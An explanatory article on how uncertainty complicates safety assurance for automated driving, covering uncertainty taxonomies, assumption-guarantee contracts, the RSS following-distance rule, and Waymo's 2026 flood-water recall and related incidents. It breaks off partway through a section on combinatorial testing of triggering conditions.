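# How uncertainty undermines the safety assurance of safety-critical systems

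## Safety assurance and the three sources of uncertainty

A safety-critical system is a technical system that can injure or kill people when it behaves wrongly, such as flight controls, a surgical robot or car brakes. Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that the risk from such a system is acceptably low. This is separate from making the system safe, since a manufacturer may have built a very safe car and still lack good grounds for saying so. Assurance has become harder as engineers have used machines in environments that nobody can describe completely, with sensors that provide noisy, incomplete data and software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules.

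Automated emergency braking shows most of the difficulty of safety assurance on a small scale. The function uses sensors to scan the road ahead and applies the brakes if a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Rueß and Burton (2022) use it as their running example in *Safe AI* and describe it as a sense-plan-act loop. In the sensing stage, software turns camera or radar data into a model of surrounding objects, such as cars and cyclists, each with a position, a box around its outline, a direction and a speed. The planning stage works out whether the car is about to hit one of them and decides whether to brake or do nothing. The acting stage sends the command to the brakes. The loop then repeats with new sensor readings as the car slows and the scene changes. Learned models, usually neural networks, now often do the sensing, while more conventional control software usually does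 the planning.

### Hazards, acceptance criteria and safety cases

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. Emergency braking has at least two. The car may fail to brake for something in its path and hit it, or it may brake hard when nothing is there, and the driver behind may run into it. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article, recounts truck drivers' complaints of false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. It also describes a federal investigation, open since May 2023, into certain Freightliner trucks. Investigators had 18 complaints, and in some of the incidents the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. These complaints establish that the hazard is real, but they don't give a rate because there is no count of trucks or kilometres driven.

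A more sensitive setting reduces one hazard, missed obstacles, but increases the other, braking for shadows. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that different safety goals can lead to conflicting acceptance criteria, and therefore treats assurance as an optimisation problem. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk, often a rate of harmful events, that the whole system must not exceed. For false braking, it might be a maximum number of unwarranted emergency stops per million kilometres. Engineers cannot set that number on technical grounds alone, because what counts as acceptable depends on the society in which the car drives.

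A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For emergency braking, the top claim might be that the function is acceptably safe on public roads between 10 and 145 km/h. Narrower claims support it, backed by test reports, analyses and field data. Rueß and Burton contrast safety cases with standards that prescribe activities and follow the pattern "if you do this, the system is safe". Following a good process is some evidence of a good product, but a safety case has to present evidence about the product itself.

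Passing an official test shows less than a safety case does. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires emergency braking to operate at speeds above 10 and below 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and below 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the test vehicle or the mannequin. Manufacturers asked for some allowance for variability, such as a pass for five successful runs out of seven, but the agency refused. It also conceded that a standard of this kind cannot efficiently test the variability of real traffic. The standard includes two tests for false activation, which cannot show how often a car will brake unnecessarily over years of driving.

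Even the idealised tests have proved hard. In its press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA describes automatic emergency braking as standard on almost all light vehicles and proposes moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, model-year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking.

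### When nothing is broken

Safety engineers for vehicle electronics have traditionally looked for malfunctions. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by random part failures, such as a radar losing power, and by mistakes built into the system, such as a software routine that divides by zero. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, trace how a fault could lead to a dangerous action, and block that path.

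ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification or performance is insufficient, and it includes foreseeable misuse. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode in which four circumstances coincided: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. In SOTIF terms, this combination was a triggering condition, a condition in the environment that exposes an insufficiency and starts hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency was presumably present on every earlier drive but did no harm until these circumstances coincided.

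Gansch and Adee (2020), researchers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, explain in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* why uncertainty cannot be treated as one more malfunction. A malfunction is a deviation from a well-defined specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for a complex automated vehicle. Without one, an engineer has nothing to measure the deviation against. A car needs analysis of both malfunctions and uncertainty, and the two can be hard to separate. For example, mud on a radar cover breaks nothing, yet NHTSA counts a loss of performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor as a malfunction that the car must detect and report to the driver.

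### Three assumptions that no longer hold

Rueß and Burton argue that traditional assurance relies on the assumptions that a human can take over, that the system's behaviour is deterministic and therefore testable, and that a well-defined setting is completely specified before operation begins. They think all three assumptions fail for systems of this type.

A driver cannot serve as the fallback for emergency braking, because the function has to act faster than a person can react. It activates because the driver has not acted. The driver can still steer and brake for the rest of the journey, so the assumption of a human fallback holds for the car as a whole except during the second or so when emergency braking is needed.

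Engineers can test a system efficiently if it does the same thing every time under the same conditions. A trained neural network with fixed parameters will normally return the same output for the same input, although Rueß and Burton write that AI systems give up testability by admitting non-determinism. The larger problem seems to be the sensitivity they describe elsewhere in the same text. A small change to the input can change the output completely, so a passed test is little evidence of how the system will handle a similar case. Learning is also not the only cause of poor testability. Their example of "untestable" software is a vehicle acceleration control that NASA examined, in which several program threads read the sensors at uncoordinated times.

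Losing the complete specification is probably the most serious of these failures, since engineers judge both malfunctions and test results against a specification. Certification regimes expect a correct and complete one in advance. But emergency braking has to handle whatever happens to be on a public road, and Rueß and Burton observe that people turn to AI mainly for situations whose details they cannot know ahead of time. They conclude that neither ISO 26262 nor DO-178C, the corresponding software standard in aviation, readily applies. They call their text a thought outline and say that many of its claims still need to be substantiated or disproved, which is fair, since they argue from engineering experience and not from accident statistics.

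### Where the uncertainty comes from

Rueß and Burton then name three sources of uncertainty, which follow the loop from the road to the brake pedal.

The operating domain is too large and unpredictable to specify in full. It contains rare cases that nobody has thought of, and it changes over time. A description of city traffic that was adequate when engineers designed a car may be out of date before the car is scrapped.

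Sensor data about that domain is incomplete and noisy. Physical features of the surroundings can also produce misleading readings. Lens flare distorts a camera image, and a manhole cover can return a radar echo where there is no obstacle.

The perception and decision functions add their own errors. A neural network depends on training data that may represent the road poorly. Training is a search with random elements, and the trained network can be wrong even on examples from its training set. Its performance on new examples is hard to predict.

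These sources are connected. Engineers often adopt machine learning because the surroundings are complex and the sensor data noisy, and nobody can write rules that detect a pedestrian in those conditions. The learned function handles some of that uncertainty but also adds more. The car may still be safer with it, since hand-written rules might well miss more pedestrians. But assurance becomes harder, because the engineer now has to account for the errors of a component whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

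The three-way split comes from Lovell's 1995 taxonomy of uncertainty in decision making, which placed uncertainty in the world, the evidence and the decision maker. Lovell's decision maker suffers from memory lapses, lack of time and mistaken mental models. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) adopts the taxonomy and renames the categories as the environment, the observations and the technical system. The transfer works because a person making a decision and a car braking both act on evidence about the world. The taxonomy sorts uncertainties by where they arise, but it doesn't show how much each source contributes to the risk. Simon Burton also co-wrote both papers that apply the split to machines, so their agreement is not independent support.

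In a real incident, the sources are hard to separate. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat might step out between parked vans at night. The situation is uncommon, the camera image is dim and grainy, and the network was trained on few similar examples, so it detects the person half a second late. All three sources contributed to the delay, and fixing one might have been enough to prevent it. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the same spread from stage to stage in cyber-physical systems generally, in which software controls physical processes. An error in estimating the present state passes into the prediction, then into the decision and the action. Across the 186 studies in their survey, uncertainty about safety and specifications was the most common category, ahead of uncertainty about the environment and about models. They searched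 mainly in venues for software engineering, testing and dependability, so the ranking partly reflects what those communities write about.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

An engineer can use the three sources to find where uncertainty enters. Uncertainty can also be classified by the kind of ignorance involved, which determines whether more data would help.

Aleatoric uncertainty is random variation. In a petition to NHTSA, carmakers cited the agency's research on three vehicles travelling at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the time to collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers about 1.7 metres in that time. To the extent that this variation comes from chance differences between runs, it is aleatoric, and more runs would measure it more precisely but not reduce it.

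Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about something already in the model. For example, engineers may know that darkness affects pedestrian detection but not how often their system misses a person in dark clothing on a wet road at night. More night recordings would help them estimate that rate more precisely.

Ontological uncertainty means not knowing that something belongs in the model. Suppose the engineers designed the function before electric scooters became common. Their model contains pedestrians, who are upright and slow, and cyclists, who are seated and fast. A scooter rider, who stands upright and moves at 20 km/h, fits neither class, and no amount of data about pedestrians and cyclists would have revealed the gap.

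Gansch and Adee explain the three kinds of uncertainty with an imaginary universe that appears to have two planets. An observer who records only how often each planet appears in each region of space has a probabilistic model, and within that model the uncertainty about a planet's exact position at a given moment is aleatoric. The observed frequencies also differ from the true ones. This gap is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with every observation. Later the planets move in a way that fits neither the recorded frequencies nor Newton's laws for two bodies, because there is a third planet, and the observer's uncertainty about it until then was ontological.

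The example also shows that randomness depends on the model as well as the world. Newton's equations describe the same two planets without randomness. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given model, and an engineer who adds brake temperature to the model may find that it explains some of the 0.15 seconds previously treated as chance. Khan and colleagues similarly observe that uncertainty about weather is aleatoric when it comes from natural variation and epistemic when engineers have modelled or tested the weather poorly.

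Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred too. As a rule of thumb, they treat an inaccurate model as an epistemic problem and an incorrect model as an ontological one, usually revealed by surprise. Once somebody has noticed the scooter, it becomes an ordinary gap in knowledge that data can fill. Redundant sensors or a network that outputs low confidence scores can help with known gaps, but Gansch and Adee doubt that these measures help much with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. They put more trust in observing the system in the field. They also hold that ontological uncertainty never disappears entirely for a vehicle on open roads, and that the safety case should address it explicitly.

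### The condition that the system has to meet

Burton and Herd express the assurance task as a contract between assumptions and guarantees. Let $I$ be the set of all possible inputs, $i$ one of them, and $M(i)$ the output of the learned function for that input. $A(i)$ is true when the input satisfies the assumptions. Some of these concern the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers designed the system and in which it may operate; others concern the rest of the system, such as the quality of the sensor readings. $G(i, M(i))$ is true when the output satisfies the guarantee for that input. The strict form of the contract is

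$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

or, in words, whenever the assumptions hold, so does the guarantee. For pedestrian braking, $A$ might say that the car is travelling between 10 and 73 km/h, that the camera is clean and that no snow covers the road. $G$ is harder to write. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is far too vague. It leaves open which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before the car does something unsafe.

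Nobody can check the strict contract for every input, and any realistic learned function will break it somewhere. Burton and Herd therefore ask for a probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

$P_{ODD}(i)$ is the probability that input $i$ occurs in operation. Each input that satisfies the assumptions is weighted by this probability, and the weighted share of these inputs for which the output satisfies the guarantee must reach the acceptance criterion $AC$. $AC$ is expressed here as a minimum probability of success, so a tolerable failure probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes $AC = 0.9999$.

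A success rate of 0.9999 means little until it is clear what counts as one input. If an input is a whole encounter with a pedestrian, this rate allows one failed encounter in 10,000. If it is a single image from a camera that takes 30 a second, the rate allows a failure about every five and a half minutes. Those failures could be harmless when scattered but fatal when they occur on several images in a row.

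Inputs that violate $A$ drop out of both sums, so narrowing the assumptions can make the condition easier to satisfy. If the assumptions exclude darkness, a system that misses every pedestrian at night can still pass. Meeting the condition is therefore only as convincing as the separate argument that the assumptions are reasonable and stay true on the road. Burton states that such an argument is necessary but leaves it outside the scope of that paper.

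Each source of uncertainty affects particular terms. The unpredictable domain affects $I$, because nobody can list all the inputs, and $P_{ODD}$, because nobody knows exactly how often each one occurs. A failure rate from testing therefore only approximates the real one. Changes on the road can also make $A$ false after release. The semantic gap, which is the difference between the system's intended and specified behavior, affects $G$.

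Imperfect sensors affect both $i$ and the part of $A$ that concerns the readings. Because $i$ is a sensor reading and not the scene itself, a manhole cover and a stationary car may produce nearly the same $i$ even though $G$ requires opposite outputs. Recorded test data have the same defect, so the evidence does too. Errors in the perception and decision functions appear in $M(i)$. People would still have to choose $AC$ even with better sensors or networks.

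The formula accounts for some kinds of uncertainty better than others. It represents aleatoric uncertainty through the probability distribution $P_{ODD}$. Epistemic uncertainty means that some values in the formula are wrong or imprecise, and statistics can often put bounds on the error. Ontological uncertainty means that some inputs are missing, and the formula doesn't show that they are. Burton and Herd connect this with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are not. The aim of assurance is to make the release of a product a decision under risk. In an open environment, however, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, which is worse than what Knight called uncertainty.

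Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for a further doubt, about whether the safety case itself is complete and valid. The evidence may fail to show that the car meets the condition when it does, or may look sufficient when the car falls short.

Engineers who want to justify a claim of this form have to address its parts roughly in order. They specify the assumptions and the safe behaviour, and estimate how many hazardous conditions their list has missed. They account for sensor noise, blind spots and failures that several sensors share. They can then use the safety goal of the whole car to derive limits on how often and how badly perception may err, and test the learned function against those limits. During operation, the car can act on estimates of its own uncertainty, for instance by slowing down. Engineers check the predicted rates against operating records from before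 and after release. The safety case brings the evidence together so that someone can judge how much confidence it deserves.

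## Specifying safe behaviour where not every condition can be listed

Engineers cannot test a system against the contract of assumptions and guarantees until they have written both down. For a self-driving car in a city, they must decide in advance where and when it may drive, what could go wrong there, and what it should do in each case. Flood water is a well-documented hazard that repeatedly trapped or halted Waymo's driverless taxis during 2026.

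### From the operating domain to the required behaviour

Specifying safe behaviour starts with describing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is permitted to operate. The definition in SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, includes limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road and traffic features. A robotaxi's ODD might cover mapped streets in one city with speed limits up to 65 km/h, by day and night, in anything short of heavy rain. Each of those terms needs a measurable meaning. "Heavy rain" might be set at 10 millimetres an hour, but an airport gauge can be dry while a street across town is flooded, so someone also has to choose which instrument to use.

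Engineers next identify hazards by asking how anything the car does or fails to do could hurt somebody within that domain. Water on the road creates at least two hazards. The car may drive into the water and lose control. It may also stop in a live lane, where another vehicle can hit it or an ambulance can get stuck behind it.

For each hazard they then list triggering conditions. Water may collect in the dark under a bridge, look like wet asphalt under street lamps, or spout from a manhole so that it seems deeper than it is. Single conditions are manageable, but dangerous situations often arise only when several occur together, like the four circumstances behind the fatal crash with the white truck. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations, and conditions such as depth and brightness, which can take many values, add more.

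The specification also has to state the required behaviour for each condition, or for each group of similar ones. "Never enter standing water" is easy to check, but it would halt the car at every puddle. "Do not enter water deeper than 15 centimetres" is closer to what people want, but it requires the car to estimate depth, which a camera cannot easily do through a reflective surface. Engineers also have to specify what the car should do when it can't tell how deep the water is, and what it should do after stopping.

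ISO 21448 sorts the resulting scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are for a robotaxi in the rain.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a shallow puddle that the car can cross at any permitted speed | Area 2: deep water in an underpass, for which the car has no adequate response yet |
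| **Unknown** | Area 4: harmless foam drifting across the lane, if nobody on the team has thought of it | Area 3: water hiding an open manhole, if nobody on the team has thought of it |

Engineers aim to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They shrink the known area by changing the design, the required response or the ODD. The unknown area is harder to shrink because someone must first discover each scenario, which then becomes a known hazard that still needs a remedy. Estimating how much the list omits is a separate statistical problem.

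The sorting also relies on engineers judging known scenarios correctly. A team may list a scenario, specify a response and, believing the response is good enough, classify the scenario as not hazardous. If that belief is wrong, the mistake can remain for a long time, since people searching for unknown scenarios have no reason to recheck one already on the list.

### The semantic gap and its causes

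Even a long list of scenarios leaves a semantic gap between intention and specification. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the definition by Bergenhem and colleagues, who describe the gap as the difference between implicit, ambiguous intentions and an explicit specification that covers less than was intended. The paper then gives three causes of the gap.

One reason is that the environment is too complex and unpredictable for anyone to describe in full. People who ask for a car that drives safely in the rain want it to be safe in any rain the city gets, but the specification covers only the kinds of rain that someone thought of.

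The system's own complexity, including its interactions with other machines and with people, is another. Parts that behave acceptably alone can behave unexpectedly together. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025), as California expects human drivers to do. But the cars also followed cautious confirmation protocols introduced during the company's early deployment. CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), a reprint of Waymo's own account, describes this strategy as effective during smaller outages. In this one, the scale of the disruption overwhelmed parts of the system, and the company took its cars off the road. Testing one car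 at one dark junction would probably not have revealed the problem.

The third cause is the transfer of judgement from people to the system. A driving instructor can say "follow the car in front" and rely on the learner to know not to follow it into a garage. Laws that require drivers to take reasonable care depend on the same kind of understanding. At a flooded street, a person might look at how far the water comes up the kerb, watch another car go through, and turn round if the trip isn't worth the risk. Software lacks this understanding unless somebody supplies it, and Rueß and Burton doubt that anyone can specify human intuition or ethical judgement.

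A semantic gap is hard to find by testing, because engineers usually derive their tests from the specification. A car that slows down for water passes a test that requires it to slow down. The gap shows when the car meets the specification and people still judge the result to be wrong. The gap also affects the acceptance criterion, as Rueß and Burton note, since a limit on injuries would leave out the harm that blocking a fire engine causes elsewhere.

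### A precise rule for following distance

Where engineers cannot list every condition, they can still specify some safe behaviour by turning a vague duty into a formula. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, do this for the legal duty of care. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

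The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs a moment to respond, during which it may even be speeding up, and then it brakes too. The gap is safe if both cars come to a stop without touching. The minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; \rho v_r + \frac{a_r \rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_r \rho)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f}\right\}$$

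Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a_r$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the weakest braking it will then apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which gives the rear car extra room. Taking the maximum turns negative results into zero.

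Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + \frac{21.5^2}{8} - \frac{400}{16} \approx 43.2 \text{ m}$$

If the engineers assume that it will brake at no more than 6 m/s², the last term grows from 25 to 33.3 metres and the required gap falls to 34.8 metres.

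Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying the rule never hits the one in front, provided that the assumptions hold and nobody drives backwards. They call the situation dangerous as soon as the gap drops below $d_{\min}$. For the next $\rho$ seconds, the rear car must keep within its acceleration limit, and after that it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay where it is. The proof is by induction over time. The car starts in a safe situation, and the gap must become dangerous before a collision can happen. When it becomes dangerous, the formula guarantees enough room for the required response. The car therefore reaches either a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument applies from there.

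In traffic, the car can apply this reasoning to each neighbour separately. Each neighbour places an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car satisfies them all by obeying the lowest. Some sensible-sounding rules can't be combined this way. If the car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

RSS has a considerable advantage over a list of scenarios because engineers don't need to know why the car ahead might brake. The calculation is the same for a dog, a fallen ladder or a driver's mistake. Rueß and Burton describe a similar aim for emergency braking. They call the set of known safe states the safety envelope $S$, and the braking function is safe if its actions always keep the car inside $S$. They assume that somebody can identify such an envelope, and RSS supplies one for car-following.

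### What the proof leaves open

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for RSS partly by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. They put the human rate at about one fatality per million hours of driving and want machines to be a thousand times safer. They estimate that demonstrating this statistically would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A simulator would itself need validation, because a new driving policy might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in ways nobody had modelled. Passing a list of scenarios is weak evidence about other scenarios, and developers may tune the car to the list. These are good reasons to want something besides mileage, but they don't show that a car with RSS needs no road evidence, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that some road testing is warranted.

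The front car may brake harder than the 6 m/s² the rule assumes, as many cars can on a dry road. Suppose it brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car keeps the 34.8-metre gap but does no better than the rule requires. The rear car then has about 8.3 metres too little room to stop, and hits a stationary vehicle at roughly 29 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case, but argue that assuming harder braking makes driving impractical. If the rule assumed no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat every moving vehicle as if it stood still, and the gap in this example would grow to 68 metres. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ on wet or icy roads.

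Choosing the limit in public is fair, and better than letting each manufacturer hide it in code. But it does more to settle who is at fault than to prevent the crash. A regulation that sets the limit at 6 m/s² doesn't stop the driver ahead from braking at 8 m/s², and the people in the rear car get hurt even if their car complied. The assumption that drivers brake no harder than the limit therefore needs its own evidence, such as how often they exceed it and how close the following car usually is when they do.

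The formula also assumes that its inputs are correct. If the sensors put the front car's speed at 20 m/s when it is really 19, the calculated gap is about 2.4 metres too short, and if they miss the car, the rule cannot be applied. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore separate planning from sensing and propose redundant sensors to control sensing errors. This makes each part easier to examine, but the guarantee that the car will not cause a crash depends on both, and the induction covers only planning.

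Another limit of RSS is that it defines responsibility for accidents and doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid them all. No rule can stop other vehicles from hitting a car that they have boxed in on a motorway, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They aim for a car that never causes an accident and that compensates for reasonable mistakes by others. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no accidents of the kinds that the model covers. The model doesn't cover flood water. Its following-distance formula uses speeds, accelerations and a response time, so a car can keep the required distance from the vehicle ahead while both drive into a flooded underpass.

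### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and slowed but drove on. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the water swept the car away. Nobody was hurt. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system.

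According to the filing, the car may slow but not stop after detecting such water on a higher-speed road, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The word "potentially" suggests that the system detected the danger with some uncertainty and responded to that uncertainty in the wrong way. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle or a vague shape in the distance because it gives the car time to check again, but a car that only slows down will still drive into deep water. The filing gives no cause, so it isn't clear whether an engineer wrote a rule to slow down or a learned planner arrived at that behaviour. In either case, the engineers probably knew about the scenario but misjudged how the car would handle it. The school-bus recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) looks similar, since those cars stopped for the bus and then set off too early.

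Waymo's interim remedy, on the day of the incident, narrowed the ODD without changing this response. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with an elevated risk of flooded, higher-speed roads. In a letter of May 11, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. More than six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described the company's response as tighter weather constraints and work on additional software safeguards, and mentioned no finished remedy. For its later recall over freeway construction zones, by contrast, Waymo named software changes in the filing itself, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

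The narrower domain did not keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater in Atlanta on May 20. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before any flash-flood advisory went out (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company also uses other signals, but evidently those did not keep its cars away from the water either. An empty car drove into a flooded road and stood there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026). Journal-Constitution videographer Rachael Knudsen was in another Waymo that got stuck three times on what is normally a 20-minute commute. It first pulled over, for safety, into a flooded church car park. Later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and under a bridge it took the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through.

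Six months later, San Francisco saw mostly the opposite failure, over-caution. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that on the morning of November 18 a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere said that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it met flooded streets. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026), yet the mayor counted at least five cars immobile on flooded streets. The company suspended the service at around 11 a.m., after the Oak Street car had blocked traffic. A Waymo in Austin had been similarly over-cautious in early May, when it held up traffic at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, as FOX 7 Austin reported.

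These incidents suggest that the recall described the problem too narrowly. They don't prove that the interim remedy failed to do what it was meant to do, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads and several of the later incidents happened on city streets. The incidents may also have different causes. The April car detected the water and slowed, whereas Knudsen's entered a flooded road at normal speed, which looks more like a failure to recognise the water. Engineers need the vehicle's logs to tell whether to correct the sensing or the required response.

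### Choosing between narrower domains, general rules and examples

Waymo's reaction in April shows why a company might narrow the domain first. It can do so within hours, without retraining a network or proving anything about a new manoeuvre, and the safety argument becomes shorter because it covers fewer conditions. Narrowing the domain also reduces service in a way the public can see. In May, the company paused operations in five cities because of flooded streets. The ODD is meant to keep cars out of conditions they cannot handle, so such pauses are not a failure of assurance.

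The more serious failure occurs when a car is already outside the ODD and neither it nor the operator has noticed. To comply with a restriction on flooded roads, the car or its operator must recognise or predict a flood soon enough to avoid it. In Atlanta, roads that had been within the ODD fell outside it while cars were driving. Engineers can look for this failure by counting how often cars meet excluded conditions during operation. If that happens regularly, the ODD describes the conditions the company wants its cars to operate in rather than those they actually meet.

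General rules work best when a few measurable quantities determine what is safe, as they do for following distance. Engineers can inspect the assumptions and, after a crash, work out which one was false. For example, if a log shows that the rear car kept the required gap and the front car braked at 8 m/s², they can tell that the assumed maximum braking rate needs to change. Rules fail when the situation depends on something they omit. The dark traffic signals also show a weakness peculiar to fleets. Every car follows the same rule, so a small delay that is harmless at one junction can occur at hundreds of junctions on the same evening. Engineers have to look for this across the whole fleet, because each car may be obeying its instructions.

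For some tasks nobody can write a usable rule. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* observes that a pedestrian in an image is an emergent phenomenon that no single pixel contains. Flood water is much the same. Developers therefore specify by example, which can capture distinctions that people make easily but cannot put into words. They train a network on many images labelled with the correct answers. Rueß and Burton point out that the training data then has to serve as a specification, with the inputs describing the operating conditions and the labels describing the intended result.

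Such a specification is hard to review. A reader can search a written document for the word "flood" and find it missing, but a million images may include plenty of floods and still omit an important kind. If every flooded street in the data has brown water and daylight, the network may have learned to recognise brown water in daylight. Test images from the same collection won't expose this, and the first sign may be a car that enters clear water at night at normal speed. Engineers can add examples of the new case, but they can't find and correct a faulty clause, so they have to retest the retrained network on cases that it used to handle. Examples of human driving also contain human mistakes. On the morning of the Oak Street blockage, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people whose cars had got stuck in flood water.

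A manufacturer will need all of these methods and must decide which part of the task to give to each. For flood water, it seems reasonable to have a network trained on examples estimate where the water is and how deep it might be, and to specify the car's response in a written rule that people can check, including what the car should do when the estimate is unreliable. Until that rule is ready, the manufacturer can limit the ODD, provided that somebody can tell in time when the limit applies. Waymo's second San Francisco pause met this condition. The forecasts came days ahead, and the company stopped its service at 4 a.m. on November 23, explaining that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". A burst water main gives no such warning, and Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to flooding from one.

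## Estimating how many hazardous conditions have been missed

An assessor can check every entry in a manufacturer's list of triggering conditions and still not know what is missing from it. The search for more conditions could always continue, so someone has to decide when to stop. ISO 21448 sets a goal for this decision but no numerical threshold. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario has to be "sufficiently small", and the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of the four SOTIF areas represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team could therefore find 500 new conditions, shrink the unknown hazardous area considerably, and still miss one that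 its cars meet every week.

### What different searches miss

Most searches for hazardous conditions start with experts. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes a process in which engineers collect possible triggering conditions from standards and earlier research, give them measurable parameters and run them in simulation. They compare each run with the function's normal performance to find which conditions matter and at what threshold. For example, this can turn a general concern about rain into a specific rainfall rate. But the paper notes that people cannot cover real-world conditions by hand, and experts are likely to overlook conditions that nobody has encountered yet.

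Engineers can extend the list by combining its entries. Night, rain and a bridge overhead give eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Time | Weather | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Open sky |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Bridge |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Bridge |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Open sky |

None of these tests has rain at night under a bridge, where flood water is especially hard to see.

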